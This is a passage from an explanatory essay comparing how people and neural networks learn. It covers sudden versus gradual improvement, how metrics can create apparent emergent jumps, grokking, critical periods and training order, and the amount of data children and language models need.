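Musfeld and Oberauer then fitted a statistical model that describes each person by two numbers, the point at which improvement begins (the onset) and how fast it proceeds after that (the rate). Someone who gains a little from every repetition has an early onset and a low rate, while someone who catches on late and then improves quickly has a late onset and a high rate. The model also estimates who learned at all, because in a typical experiment of this kind many people never get better at the repeated list, and including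 them would make everyone else's learning look slower than it was.

The people who learned began improving after a delay, then improved much faster than the average suggested and soon reached perfect recall. The two experiments differed in how many people learned and how late they began, but once people had begun, they improved at similar rates in both. The smooth average in the Hebb task therefore mostly reflects how many people have started improving so far.

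They seem to catch on to the repetition itself. After each trial, the experimenters asked people whether they had seen that list or array before. Everyone who both noticed the repetition and learned from it noticed it before they improved or at the same time. Earlier studies had reported that awareness made no difference. Musfeld and Oberauer re-examined three of them and found that the original analysis let repeated and new lists start from different levels of performance, even though a list that will later be repeated is as new as any other when it first appears. When they reanalysed the same data with a common starting level, they found strong evidence for an effect of awareness.

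Three problems remain, though they count more against the explanation than against the finding that individuals start late and then improve steeply. People who reported noticing nothing still improved very slightly on the consonants. Some patients with amnesia also show the Hebb effect, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that depends on remembering earlier occasions. And because the model allows each person only one onset and one rate, it could not have detected a plateau partway through learning, like the telegraphers'.

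### Skills that still look gradual

The tasks with the clearest jumps all involve noticing something, such as a rule, a signal or a repeated list. Skills that involve making a movement more precisely seem to improve more gradually. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, a study of keyhole surgery, trainees tied the same knot 69 times, and most of their individual curves fitted a simple exponential. The group curves needed a formula with a fast part and a slow part. Averaging had changed the shape, as Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort would have expected, but the individual curves also showed gradual improvement.

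People can also learn a sequence without being aware of it, and researchers have found that this learning grows with the number of repetitions. *Order, please!*, a study of visual search, contrasts this with how people learn when they know there is a sequence, which can take only one or a few exposures.

Orth, Davids and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing*, found both gradual and sudden improvement among beginners. Seven people each climbed the same route 42 times over seven weeks, while a sensor at the hip measured how jerky their movements were. Four became smoother gradually, two improved suddenly, and one became no smoother but did climb further. The two who improved suddenly appeared to have found a new way of moving, with the side of the body turned to the wall. The four who improved gradually got better at what they could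 already do. Seven people sorted by eye are not much evidence, but the distinction is plausible because people need time to refine a method but can sometimes find a better one quickly.

People learn only some skills gradually, so anyone who bases a forecast about AI on gradual human learning has to specify which kind of skill they mean.

### When the scoring makes the jump

A jump can also come from the scoring method. Psychologists used to score people's tracking of a moving target by how long they stayed on it. This reduces a continuous quantity, the distance from the target, to a yes or no. *Learning curves* (Bahrick, Fitts and Briggs, 1957) showed that the cut-off was arbitrary and could strongly constrain the shape of the curve. AI researchers had much the same argument in 2022 and 2023.

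*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend among the smaller models would not predict it. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply only at 13 billion weights. If this pattern is typical, a larger model might have abilities, including dangerous ones, that its predecessors showed no sign of in tests. But these scores come from separate models of different sizes, so even a real jump would not be a moment of insight in one learner.

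Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from researchers' choice of metric. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics. One gives a point only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model rates the correct option of a multiple-choice question highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching might disguise gradual gains.

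For example, suppose a task has ten steps and succeeds only if all ten are right. If each step has the same chance of being right, whatever happened in the others, the task's chance of success is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Reliability of each step | Success on the whole task | Average number of correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 8 |
| 90% | 35% | 9 |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5 |
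| 99% | 90% | 9.9 |

As accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80%, the score for whole tasks rises only to 11%. At 50%, a test of 100 tasks would most likely record no successes, and a reader might conclude that the system had learned nothing. As accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 99%, the score for whole tasks climbs from 11% to 90%, even though the average number of correct steps per task rises by less than two.

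The jump in the score still matters to anyone who uses the system. A firm that needs its accounts reconciled has little use for a system that gets nine steps out of ten right. But the jump isn't evidence that the system itself improved suddenly, and someone who had been measuring its accuracy on each step could have predicted it.

In real tasks, the steps affect each other. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave language models long chains of simple operations and supplied the plan, so that the models only had to carry it out. A model became more likely to make a mistake once the text it was working from contained its own earlier mistakes. A system that checks its work may do better than the table predicts, because it can recover from a wrong step. The tenth power shows how a score can mislead, but it is a poor way to predict how any particular product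 will perform.

### Abrupt changes within a training run

Changing the metric does not make every sudden improvement look gradual. In *Grokking*, Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round, like the hours on a clock. In the most striking case, a network trained on half of the possible division problems with 97 numbers. It solved those almost perfectly in under 1,000 training steps. On the unseen half, it showed very little ability until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to do as well.

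Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking. The network improves more slowly than a common comparison suggests, in which a pupil learns the answers by heart and one day understands them. The best-known graph makes the improvement look more sudden because its logarithmic horizontal axis squeezes the later steps together. On a linear axis, the slow climb in accuracy on unseen problems would take up most of the picture.

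In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside a network that had learned the same kind of wrap-around addition and found that it computed the answers with sines and cosines. They measured how much of this method was in place at each point in training, and found that it had been growing steadily while the score on unseen problems was still poor. The score jumped only later, as further training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

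Language models also go through an abrupt change during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes induction heads, small mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Noble Harter", an induction head makes "Harter" more likely after the next "Noble". In models with at least two layers (successive stages of calculation), induction heads formed during a short window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This change appears as only a small bump on the overall loss curve.

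These cases qualify Smith and Ell's conclusion that discovering a rule must be a different kind of process from learning by small corrections. They reached it after trying several psychological models of this second kind, none of which could reproduce people's jumps. The conclusion may be right about people, whose accuracy changed within about a dozen trials. But small changes to a neural network's weights do not guarantee small changes in what it can do. Neural networks learn only by such changes, and they still gain some abilities within a small part of a training run.

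Chance also affects comparisons between models of different sizes. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models on counting and addition many times at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They then tested the models on longer problems than any in the training data. At some sizes the runs split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed, and the share that succeeded changed gradually with size. Someone who did only one run per size, which is normal for large models, might see a sudden leap or a fairly straight line depending on the seeds. This closely resembles the Hebb task, where the group also showed a smooth trend despite sharp differences between individuals.

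### How to examine a claimed jump

Suppose a provider reports that last year's assistant reconciled a set of accounts correctly in 11% of attempts and this year's in 60%. An enthusiast says that the assistant suddenly "got it", as a trainee might. He is comparing two models with one person, but we can still test whether the improvement was sudden.

The first step is to plot each learner's progress on each skill separately. For people, that means one curve per person, in small blocks of trials. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) points out that averaging over a whole training session can hide an improvement within it. For AI, it means one curve per training run and per type of task, using copies of the model saved during training where these exist. If the separate curves are as smooth as the average, learning is gradual at that level of detail. If they jump at different points,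 the slope of the average shows how an ability spreads through a group of people, runs or tasks, not how quickly any one of them changes. The assistant's 60%, for example, might combine simple accounts that it nearly always gets right with foreign-currency accounts that it nearly always gets wrong.

The next check is to change the metric. The firm could count correct steps instead of finished reconciliations, or the provider could record the probability that each model gave to the right entry. If 80% of the steps were right last year and 95% are right this year, the ten-step table accounts for the whole rise without a moment of insight. If the jump remains under every sensible metric, something probably did change abruptly between the two models, but that could as easily be the training data or a new tool as the way the model reasons.

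The last check is to look for a measure that changes before the score does. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe mice that had to lick a spout at one tone and hold back at another. Well before the mice stopped licking at the wrong tone, they began to lick later, so timing the licks revealed learning that counting right and wrong responses did not. The mice also told the tones apart better in occasional trials without a reward, which suggests that they knew the difference before they acted on it reliably. In grokking, Nanda's measurements of the sine-and-cosine method likewise revealed learning that the score did not show.

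When such a measure rises before the jump, the ability was already developing gradually, and tracking the measure may help predict similar jumps. Researchers should first test it on a training run they did not use to find it, because after any jump it is easy to find some quantity that happened to change beforehand. If researchers find no early measure, the change may have been abrupt, or they may have measured the wrong things.

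## How earlier learning shapes later learning

The hidden progress behind a sudden jump is earlier learning that later improves performance on the same task. Earlier learning also affects other tasks, for better or worse, and people often draw on human experience of this when they argue about AI. Some predict that a machine will go through the stages of childhood, so anyone who can identify its current stage can tell what comes next. Others warn that whatever a model learns first will stay with it, much as a person's first language can leave an accent in a second.

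Both assume path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order of the earlier steps as well as their total. Researchers can test for this in a network by training copies on the same material in different orders. They should repeat each order with several random seeds to distinguish the effect of order from chance. Nobody can do this with a child, which is one reason psychologists and linguists now run such experiments on networks.

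### What earlier learning does to people

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master then placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He had relied on familiar groups of pieces, much as telegraph operators rely on familiar words, so he had less to learn in each new position. The study had only three players, and later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards.

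Prior knowledge can also get in the way. Psychologists call it Einstellung (German for a mental set) when a familiar solution keeps someone from finding a better one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested this in 2008 with a chess problem that had two solutions, a well-known checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Strong players found the well-known mate and said they were looking for a faster one, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the mate they had already found. When the experimenters changed the position so that the well-known mate no longer worked, comparable players found the shorter one, so the first group had the skill to find it but was held back by the familiar solution.

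Starting age matters in language learning. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker (2018) collected answers to an online grammar quiz from about 670,000 native and non-native speakers of English. They needed such a large sample because any two of a person's age, starting age and years of experience determine the third, which makes their effects hard to separate. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar holds up until about age 17.4 and then drops. Frans van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued for a steady decline that differs between types of learner, rather than a single cut-off. The disadvantage of starting late is much better established than the age of 17.4.

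Researchers also disagree about the cause. The brain may lose flexibility on a biological timetable, or learning a first language may itself stabilize the connections that a second one would need. An ordinary neural network has no such timetable, so if it also learned a second language less well after a late start, experience alone would be enough to produce the effect.

### Whether a network's knowledge speeds up its learning

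A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can pick up the name of an animal from one trip to the zoo. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) measured this change using parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child of age *t* says a given word are proportional to *t*^*κ*. If every hour of speech counted equally, *κ* would be 1. Frank's estimates for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds become about 21 times as high between the ages of 18 and 24 months, whereas at 1 they would rise by only a third.

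Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. *κ* stayed around 1, both within training runs and across separate models trained from scratch on increasing amounts of text. The models improved with more data, but he found no sign that knowing many words made the next one easier to learn.

The cause of this large difference is unclear. Children may use the words and grammar they know to work out new words, but their memory and processing speed also improve in the first three years, and Frank's data cannot separate these effects. Parents may also report more words simply because a child has become more talkative.

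Networks can still benefit from earlier training. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched abruptly to another, imitating what happens to children adopted from abroad. A network that started with German reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than one that started with French. The chess master likewise needs less time when much of the material is familiar.

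*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) reports the opposite result for a different kind of speech network. After equal training in English, networks that had first learned Japanese or French were worse at telling English speech sounds apart than networks with no earlier language. A short period of earlier training did the most harm. The 30% in the other experiment refers to speed, while Koga and colleagues tested final accuracy. Whether earlier training helps therefore depends on the network and on what is measured, and can't be settled by the general idea that a network builds on what it knows.

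### Whether easy lessons should come first

Schools teach addition before algebra, and in 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that neural networks may also need to start with simpler material. He trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented grammar, some of which contained relative clauses. The network failed when it received the full range of sentences from the beginning, but succeeded when Elman started with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. It also succeeded on the full range if he erased its memory every few words and gradually increased the number of words between erasures. Elman called this "starting small" and suggested that young children's limited memory might help them in the same way.

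In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported results that contradicted Elman's. Their networks learned at least as well from the full language as from simple sentences first, and the advantage of starting with the full language grew as they made the invented language more like English. They suspected that Elman's very small starting weights had held his network back, in which case the apparent principle of child development was the result of a technical setting.

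Elman may still be right that limited memory helps with learning language. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, learned language better with a memory that fades like a person's. But this provides little evidence on whether giving easy lessons first helps.

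Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the ordering of lessons "curriculum learning" in 2009. One of their networks classified shapes better after starting with regular ones, such as circles and squares. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Xiaoxia Wu and colleagues compared many orderings on standard image tests and found little benefit. Networks did about as well when the pictures came in random order from a set that grew over time, so the growing set probably explained the small gain. An easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong. Frank cites work in which sorting children's language input by age or simplicity did not improve language models.

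This difference from school makes sense, because a pupil who cannot follow algebra learns little from the lesson and may not get another. A network that receives a hard example too early loses little, because similar examples keep coming and it tends to learn the common and easy patterns first anyway. Starting too early does more harm in reinforcement learning, which is why developers of agents like Karpathy's early one now build the language model first. The order of training stages can therefore matter a great deal even where the order of examples within a stage does not.

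### Early damage and bad head starts

Children born with cataracts may never see normally through the affected eye if surgeons operate too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated this in a network that sorts small photographs by the object they show. For the first part of training, they blurred the pictures by shrinking each from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. The network then trained on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs (passes through the training set), the same number as a network that saw only sharp pictures.

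If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its error could reach three times the normal level. Blurring the images for 40 epochs did the most harm during the early phase of rapid learning and almost none later. Experiments on kittens with one eye closed show a similar pattern. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extends the finding to networks whose layers only multiply and add.

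Networks recovered fully from two other kinds of bad early data, upside-down pictures and shuffled labels. Even pure noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur that photographs have no fine detail. So a critic who says that bad early data has permanently ruined a model has to specify what the model learned from it, and whether later training had to build on that.

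Earlier training can also make a network perform worse, even when the earlier data is good. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image network on a random half of a data set and then on the whole set. It classified 51.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on the whole set from random weights, although both fitted their training pictures equally well. Even a few epochs on the half set lowered accuracy on new pictures somewhat. With other training settings, the earlier training did no harm, but training on the whole set then took as long as it would have from scratch, and the final weights bore little relation to the earlier ones.

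Ash and Adams found a simple remedy. Before adding new data, they changed every weight as follows:

new weight = *λ* × old weight + a little random noise

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. This keeps much of what the network has learned while making it easier to adjust. They note that their result does not contradict the well-known benefits of pretraining when the later data are scarce.

It is hard to find a human counterpart to this effect. A student who reads half a textbook before reading all of it should not do worse than one who begins with the whole book. Einstellung looks similar, but Bilalić's players could find the better move once the familiar one was gone, whereas the network's handicap was in its weights and lowered its performance on new pictures generally. None of these training experiments tests for Einstellung. A better test would be to give a fully trained model a well-known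 puzzle with one crucial detail changed and check whether it still gives the well-known answer.

### Late starts in a second language

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, compared early and late starts in learning English. They trained two kinds of language model on 600 million tokens of English and as many of German or Finnish. Some models received both languages from the beginning, and others began English only after finishing their training on the other language. People who start English late usually end up worse at it, but the models that started late did as well as those that started early, or slightly better.

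Adults who emigrate rarely lose their first language, but these models lost nearly all of theirs once training in it stopped, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on each language for 48 epochs instead of six did not protect the first language, but mixing some of it into the later training did.

To get something like the human pattern, Constantinescu and colleagues had to make the models less flexible by hand:

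loss = loss on the second language + *λ* × penalty

The penalty grows as training changes the weights that mattered for the first language, and *λ* now sets its strength. With a strong penalty, the models kept their first language and hardly learned the second. The experiment refutes the claim that any successful learner must get worse at new languages as it masters one. The result is consistent with a biological cause in people, but the team considers it only weak evidence for one.

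Koga and colleagues reached the same conclusion with speech. Their networks did equally well or better in the second language when they started it later, and the networks trained longest on their first language lost more of it.

Plantinga and colleagues, however, argue that experience alone can produce critical-period effects. After the switch to French, their networks' accuracy in German fell to 25.9%, about the level they reached with scrambled audio. Yet when training in German resumed, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks never trained on German, and in 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had first learned English and then lost it. Adults adopted from Korea as children show a similar advantage when they relearn Korean sounds. The networks' advantage depended mostly on their lowest layers, which handle the raw sound.

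These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The networks that learned French late ended with 93.6% accuracy, against 93.7% for those that had only ever learned French, so starting late barely affected their accuracy. They kept a trace of their first language, mainly in the first four of twelve layers, whereas Koga and colleagues took their measurements at the ninth. The blur experiments also suggest that early experience lasts in the processing of raw input.

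It is still an open question whether text models keep similar traces. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) have begun to examine the models' internals in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, but they call their findings preliminary because they had only one training run per condition. Hartshorne and colleagues measured poorer learning in people who started a language late. None of the language experiments with models reproduced this effect just by postponing the second language.

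### When children and models learn in the same order

Children usually produce simple sentences such as "The boy sang" before questions, and questions before sentences with relative clauses, such as "The boy that I saw sang". *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) compared 54 Hebrew-speaking children with GPT-2 models trained from 48 random seeds. In 46 of the 48 runs, the model learned three comparable skills in the same order as the children. Three skills can be learned in six orders, so chance would produce the children's order in about eight runs.

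This is weaker evidence for common stages of development than it seems, because all 48 models read the same text. If something about the text led the models to learn simple sentences first, it would have done so in every run. The tests also differed, since the children had to use a structure in their own speech while the models only had to prefer the right form of a verb. For relative clauses, the models did better than chance only when the noun nearest to the verb happened to give the right answer. They were using a shortcut and had not really acquired this skill, which was counted as the last one they learned.

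Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that the shared order could come from how common or complex the structures are. Suppose one word makes up a thousandth of a text and another a hundred-thousandth. A slow learner who needs 50 encounters with a word will know the first after about 50,000 words of text and the second after about 5 million. A quick learner who needs only five encounters will know the first after about 5,000 words and the second after about 500,000. Both learn the common word first, even if they learn in different ways.

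Words that children learn earlier or later than their frequency would suggest are more informative. Words like "the" and "of" are among the most frequent in English, but children start using them later than many rarer nouns. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) found that language models generally learn frequent words first, including function words like these. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tried to predict the age at which children learn each word from its frequency, concreteness and word class. Adding the order in which models learned the words did not improve the prediction.

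The order of learning also changes with the training text. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found that models trained on speech to children learn what verbs mean well before their grammar catches up, while in models trained on written text the two develop more closely together. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) found that the Pythia models, which were trained mostly on written English, usually begin to learn word forms before word meanings mature. These studies use different tests, so they don't contradict each other, but they give little support to the idea that every language model must go through the same fixed stages.

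Reshuffling the same text has much less effect on the general course of learning. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. Each run had different starting weights and a different shuffling of the text. The phases of learning came at similar points in nearly all the runs, but individual answers varied more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same size typically scored about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, a score of 0.5 means that the two runs gave the same answer to about five questions in eight.

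Training also went badly wrong for two of the ten largest models, which finished with unusually low scores. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so nobody can tell from these runs which one caused the problem. Someone who had trained only one of those two models could easily have attributed its low scores to the order of the data.

Suppose a company trains an English-language assistant further on Welsh, and a critic says its clumsy Welsh will always sound like that of someone who took up the language at forty. The critic may be right about the Welsh, but the assistant has probably read far less Welsh than English, which could explain the problem by itself. To separate the effect of order from the effect of amount, the company could train several small models on English and then Welsh, and several others on the same texts mixed together from the start.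 If the models trained on English first write worse Welsh, and the gap between the groups is clearly larger than the variation within each group, the critic has a point. Constantinescu's results suggest that these models are more likely to lose their English than to end up with worse Welsh. If both groups write equally poor Welsh, the company should look for more or better Welsh text.

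## Comparing how much experience people and machines need

A model that has read very little Welsh will write poor Welsh, whatever the order of its training material. A critic may add that a child would have learned from far less. This is a claim about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or attempt, and people who doubt that general intelligence is near rely on it heavily. To check the claim, a reader has to count both learners' experience in the same unit and from a comparable starting point. A comparable starting point is hard to choose even when all the learners are people.

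### How many attempts people need

In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University and three colleagues went looking for fast learners and hardly found any. They had 27 data sets from teaching software, with 1.3 million answers by nearly 7,000 students on subjects from fractions to physics. They fitted the same formula to each set:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *n*

Here *p* is the chance that a student answers a question correctly on the first try, *n* is the number of earlier attempts at the same skill, *a* is the starting level and *b* is the learning rate. Both *a* and *b* can differ between students and between skills. The left side, called the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each percentage point is harder to gain.

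According to the summary in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), the typical student started at 65% and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Starting levels varied a lot, so a student a quarter of the way up that ranking needed about 13 attempts, while one three-quarters of the way up needed about four. When the team ranked students by learning rate instead, the figures were eight and seven. In a Carnegie Mellon press release, *The myth of the fast learner* (2023), Koedinger concluded that achievement gaps come from differences in opportunities to learn.

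In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (2024), Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found similarly small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students of six mathematics topics. All three work for the company that makes the software those students used, and they warn that the formula is very new and estimated some quantities poorly. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that college chemistry students' preparation in mathematics had almost no effect on how fast they learned.

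Justin Skycak, who has taught accelerated mathematics classes, objects in *Critique of Paper* that the count starts too late. The students practised after a lesson, and Koedinger's team treated whatever they could do at the first question as prior knowledge. Skycak imagines one student who is 75% accurate after the lesson and reaches 80% in three or four questions, and another who starts at 55% and needs 13 questions to reach 80%. The first gains 0.29 in log-odds over about 3.5 questions, or 0.08 per question. The second gains 1.19 over 13 questions, or 0.09 per question. By this measure the second student learns slightly faster, although the first may have learned more from the lesson. The objection is good because we can't tell from the practice data alone how much a student knew before the lesson and how much she learned during it.

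Lee and colleagues found a different weakness. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118% across 20 data sets, while the spread of starting levels barely changed. One possible reason is that learning curves flatten, so a straight line fitted to five attempts measures something different from one fitted to 300. The team leaves open whether students learn at very different rates.

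Still, a student who has had the lesson typically needs several attempts, not thousands. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel contrasts a student who practises a textbook problem once or twice with a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. But a full comparison also has to include the student's earlier years of school and conversation, and the model's pretraining.

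### Words heard and tokens read

The usual estimate is that a child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure Building* (2023) traces this figure to an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year. Over 13 years that comes to between 26 and 91 million, so 100 million is high. The figure is also extrapolated from children under about four.

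A model with documented training data is best for the machine side of the comparison. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That is 360,000 times the child's 100 million words. Those words come to perhaps 130 million tokens, which lowers the ratio to about 270,000. At 2 million words a year, the ratio would be about a million.

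Published estimates of this gap differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Warstadt and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put it at 1,000 to 10,000 times. The LessWrong post puts it at roughly 10,000 times, although its own figures imply more than 100,000. Patel gets "close to a million" by comparing the 200 million tokens a person hears or reads by adulthood with tens to hundreds of trillions for leading models. A ratio that high is possible only towards the top of his range for models.

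A bigger problem is that the two learners end up knowing different things. A 13-year-old speaks one or two languages, while Qwen3 can write in dozens, program, and answer questions about contract law. The ratio of how much text each took in would measure efficiency only if both had reached the same level in the same subjects. The ratio is also an average over the whole of learning. Frank found that children pick up words faster as they go along while small language models do not, so the ratio at age two would differ from the ratio at age ten.

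### What else could go into the count

Children learn from what they see as well as from words. The LessWrong post estimates how much visual information they receive, starting from about a million fibres in each optic nerve. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second. The second eye sees nearly the same scene and adds perhaps a fifth, for a total of 12 million bits per second. By age 12, after 200 million waking seconds, a child has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at roughly four bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this estimate, the child has had 15 times as much experience as a model trained on that text.

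Patel converts the same childhood and adolescence into tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. By that estimate, Qwen3 trained on hundreds or thousands of times as much data as a person receives. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye is new information. For example, a baby who looks at the ceiling for an hour receives a lot of visual data but probably learns very little from it.

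Patel also points out that people born blind lack nearly all of this input yet are as intelligent as anyone else, an argument that doesn't depend on the conversion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. He adds that a fair count would include the pictures and video used to train the models. These arguments seem to me to refute the idea that the volume of sensory data explains why people need so few words.

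Touch and movement may still give a child's words meanings that a text-only model has to work out from other words.

Evolution's contribution is harder to count because it has no natural unit. The genome, which Patel considers too small to hold what a trained network knows, carries at most 6 billion bits, or 1.5 billion tokens at four bits each. Adding these to the child's total reduces the ratio from 270,000 to about 22,000. This may undervalue the genome, since selection shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, and a bit of it could be worth far more than a bit of web text. Patel also replies that evolution might explain why models need trillions of tokens in pretraining, but not why they need so much training afterwards. An educated programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas developers still pay large numbers of experts to produce examples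 for models that have finished pretraining.

A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies train self-driving systems on data from enormous fleets. The LessWrong post objects that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. Byrnes accepts this, but he points out that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years on varied experience, take 30 hours of driving lessons and then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what the companies do now. The post's author replies that the computer in a car is too small for such a system, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive from about two years of driving experience. Until someone tries it, Byrnes has the stronger argument, because his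 comparison already allows the machine as much prior experience as the teenager.

Another way to make the comparison is to divide a model's training data by the number of times people use the model. If people hold a billion sessions with a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, each session accounts for 36,000 tokens of training, less than a short novel, whereas every human professional needs a separate education. This calculation helps compare costs, but it doesn't measure how efficiently the model learned.

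| Question | What to count | Rough result |
|---|---|---|
| How much language does each learner take in? | Words heard and training tokens | The model takes in about 270,000 times as much |
| How much information of any kind? | Sight as well as words | Anything from 15 times as much for the child to thousands of times as much for the model |
| How much does each start with? | The genome as well as words | About 22,000 to one if the genome counts as text, but the unit is doubtful |
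| Is the training worth paying for? | Training tokens per session | 36,000, if there are a billion sessions |
| How fast does a trained system learn something new? | Examples or attempts at the new task | Depends on the task |

The first row is the wrong count for arguing that AI cannot be profitable, and the fourth is the wrong count for arguing that models learn as efficiently as people.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

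Researchers can avoid much of this accounting by training a model on only as many words as a child hears and testing what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to do this since 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes two tracks, in which entrants train a language model on fewer than 100 million words or fewer than 10 million, and the organisers test it on grammar. The texts include a large share of transcribed speech.

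According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the standard tracks allow ten passes through the text and do not limit the number of calculations. A model on the larger track can therefore process a billion words, although only 100 million of them are new. Children do not hear all the conversation of their childhood ten times, so even this contest somewhat favors the machine.

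*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from changes to the network's design, the training objective and the preparation of the text. The winner used a design called LTG-BERT. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who ran the challenge, recommend it as a starting point for small models. Ordering the texts from easy to hard brought a significant improvement in only one case, which fits the weak results for such ordering elsewhere.

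*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries that used more computation scored much better, so some of the apparent progress in learning from little text may have come from the extra computation. In the third round, however, some entries beat the best methods of earlier years, and computation did not fully explain the scores, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier et al., 2025). The winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide was adjusted during training. Those are the latest published results. The 2026 round, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), extends the challenge to more languages.

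These models learn a surprising amount of grammar, but not all of it. In "What did the boy break?", a listener has to connect "what" with the empty place after "break". In 2025, researchers tested four models, including two strong BabyLM entries, on such sentences and found that the models had learned the connection only partly. The models often failed to extend it to related constructions or to recognise where English forbids it, although children learn to do all this without ten passes through the material.

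Adding pictures hasn't closed the gap either. In 2024 the organisers concluded that using visual information was still a significant challenge. One team in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025) beat earlier baselines with models trained on images and text, but those models still did worse than text-only ones on tests of language alone. If a child's advantage comes from seeing what people are talking about, researchers have not yet found how to give models the same advantage.

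Conversation might help more, since a child can ask about a word, which a model can't do during pretraining. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) introduced a track in which a larger, already trained model acts as teacher, while the pupil still gets no more than 100 million words. Good results on this track need careful interpretation because the pupil's word count excludes the teacher's training data. The teacher may have learned from trillions of tokens and can pass on some of the benefit through its corrections.

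### Efficiency as a definition of intelligence

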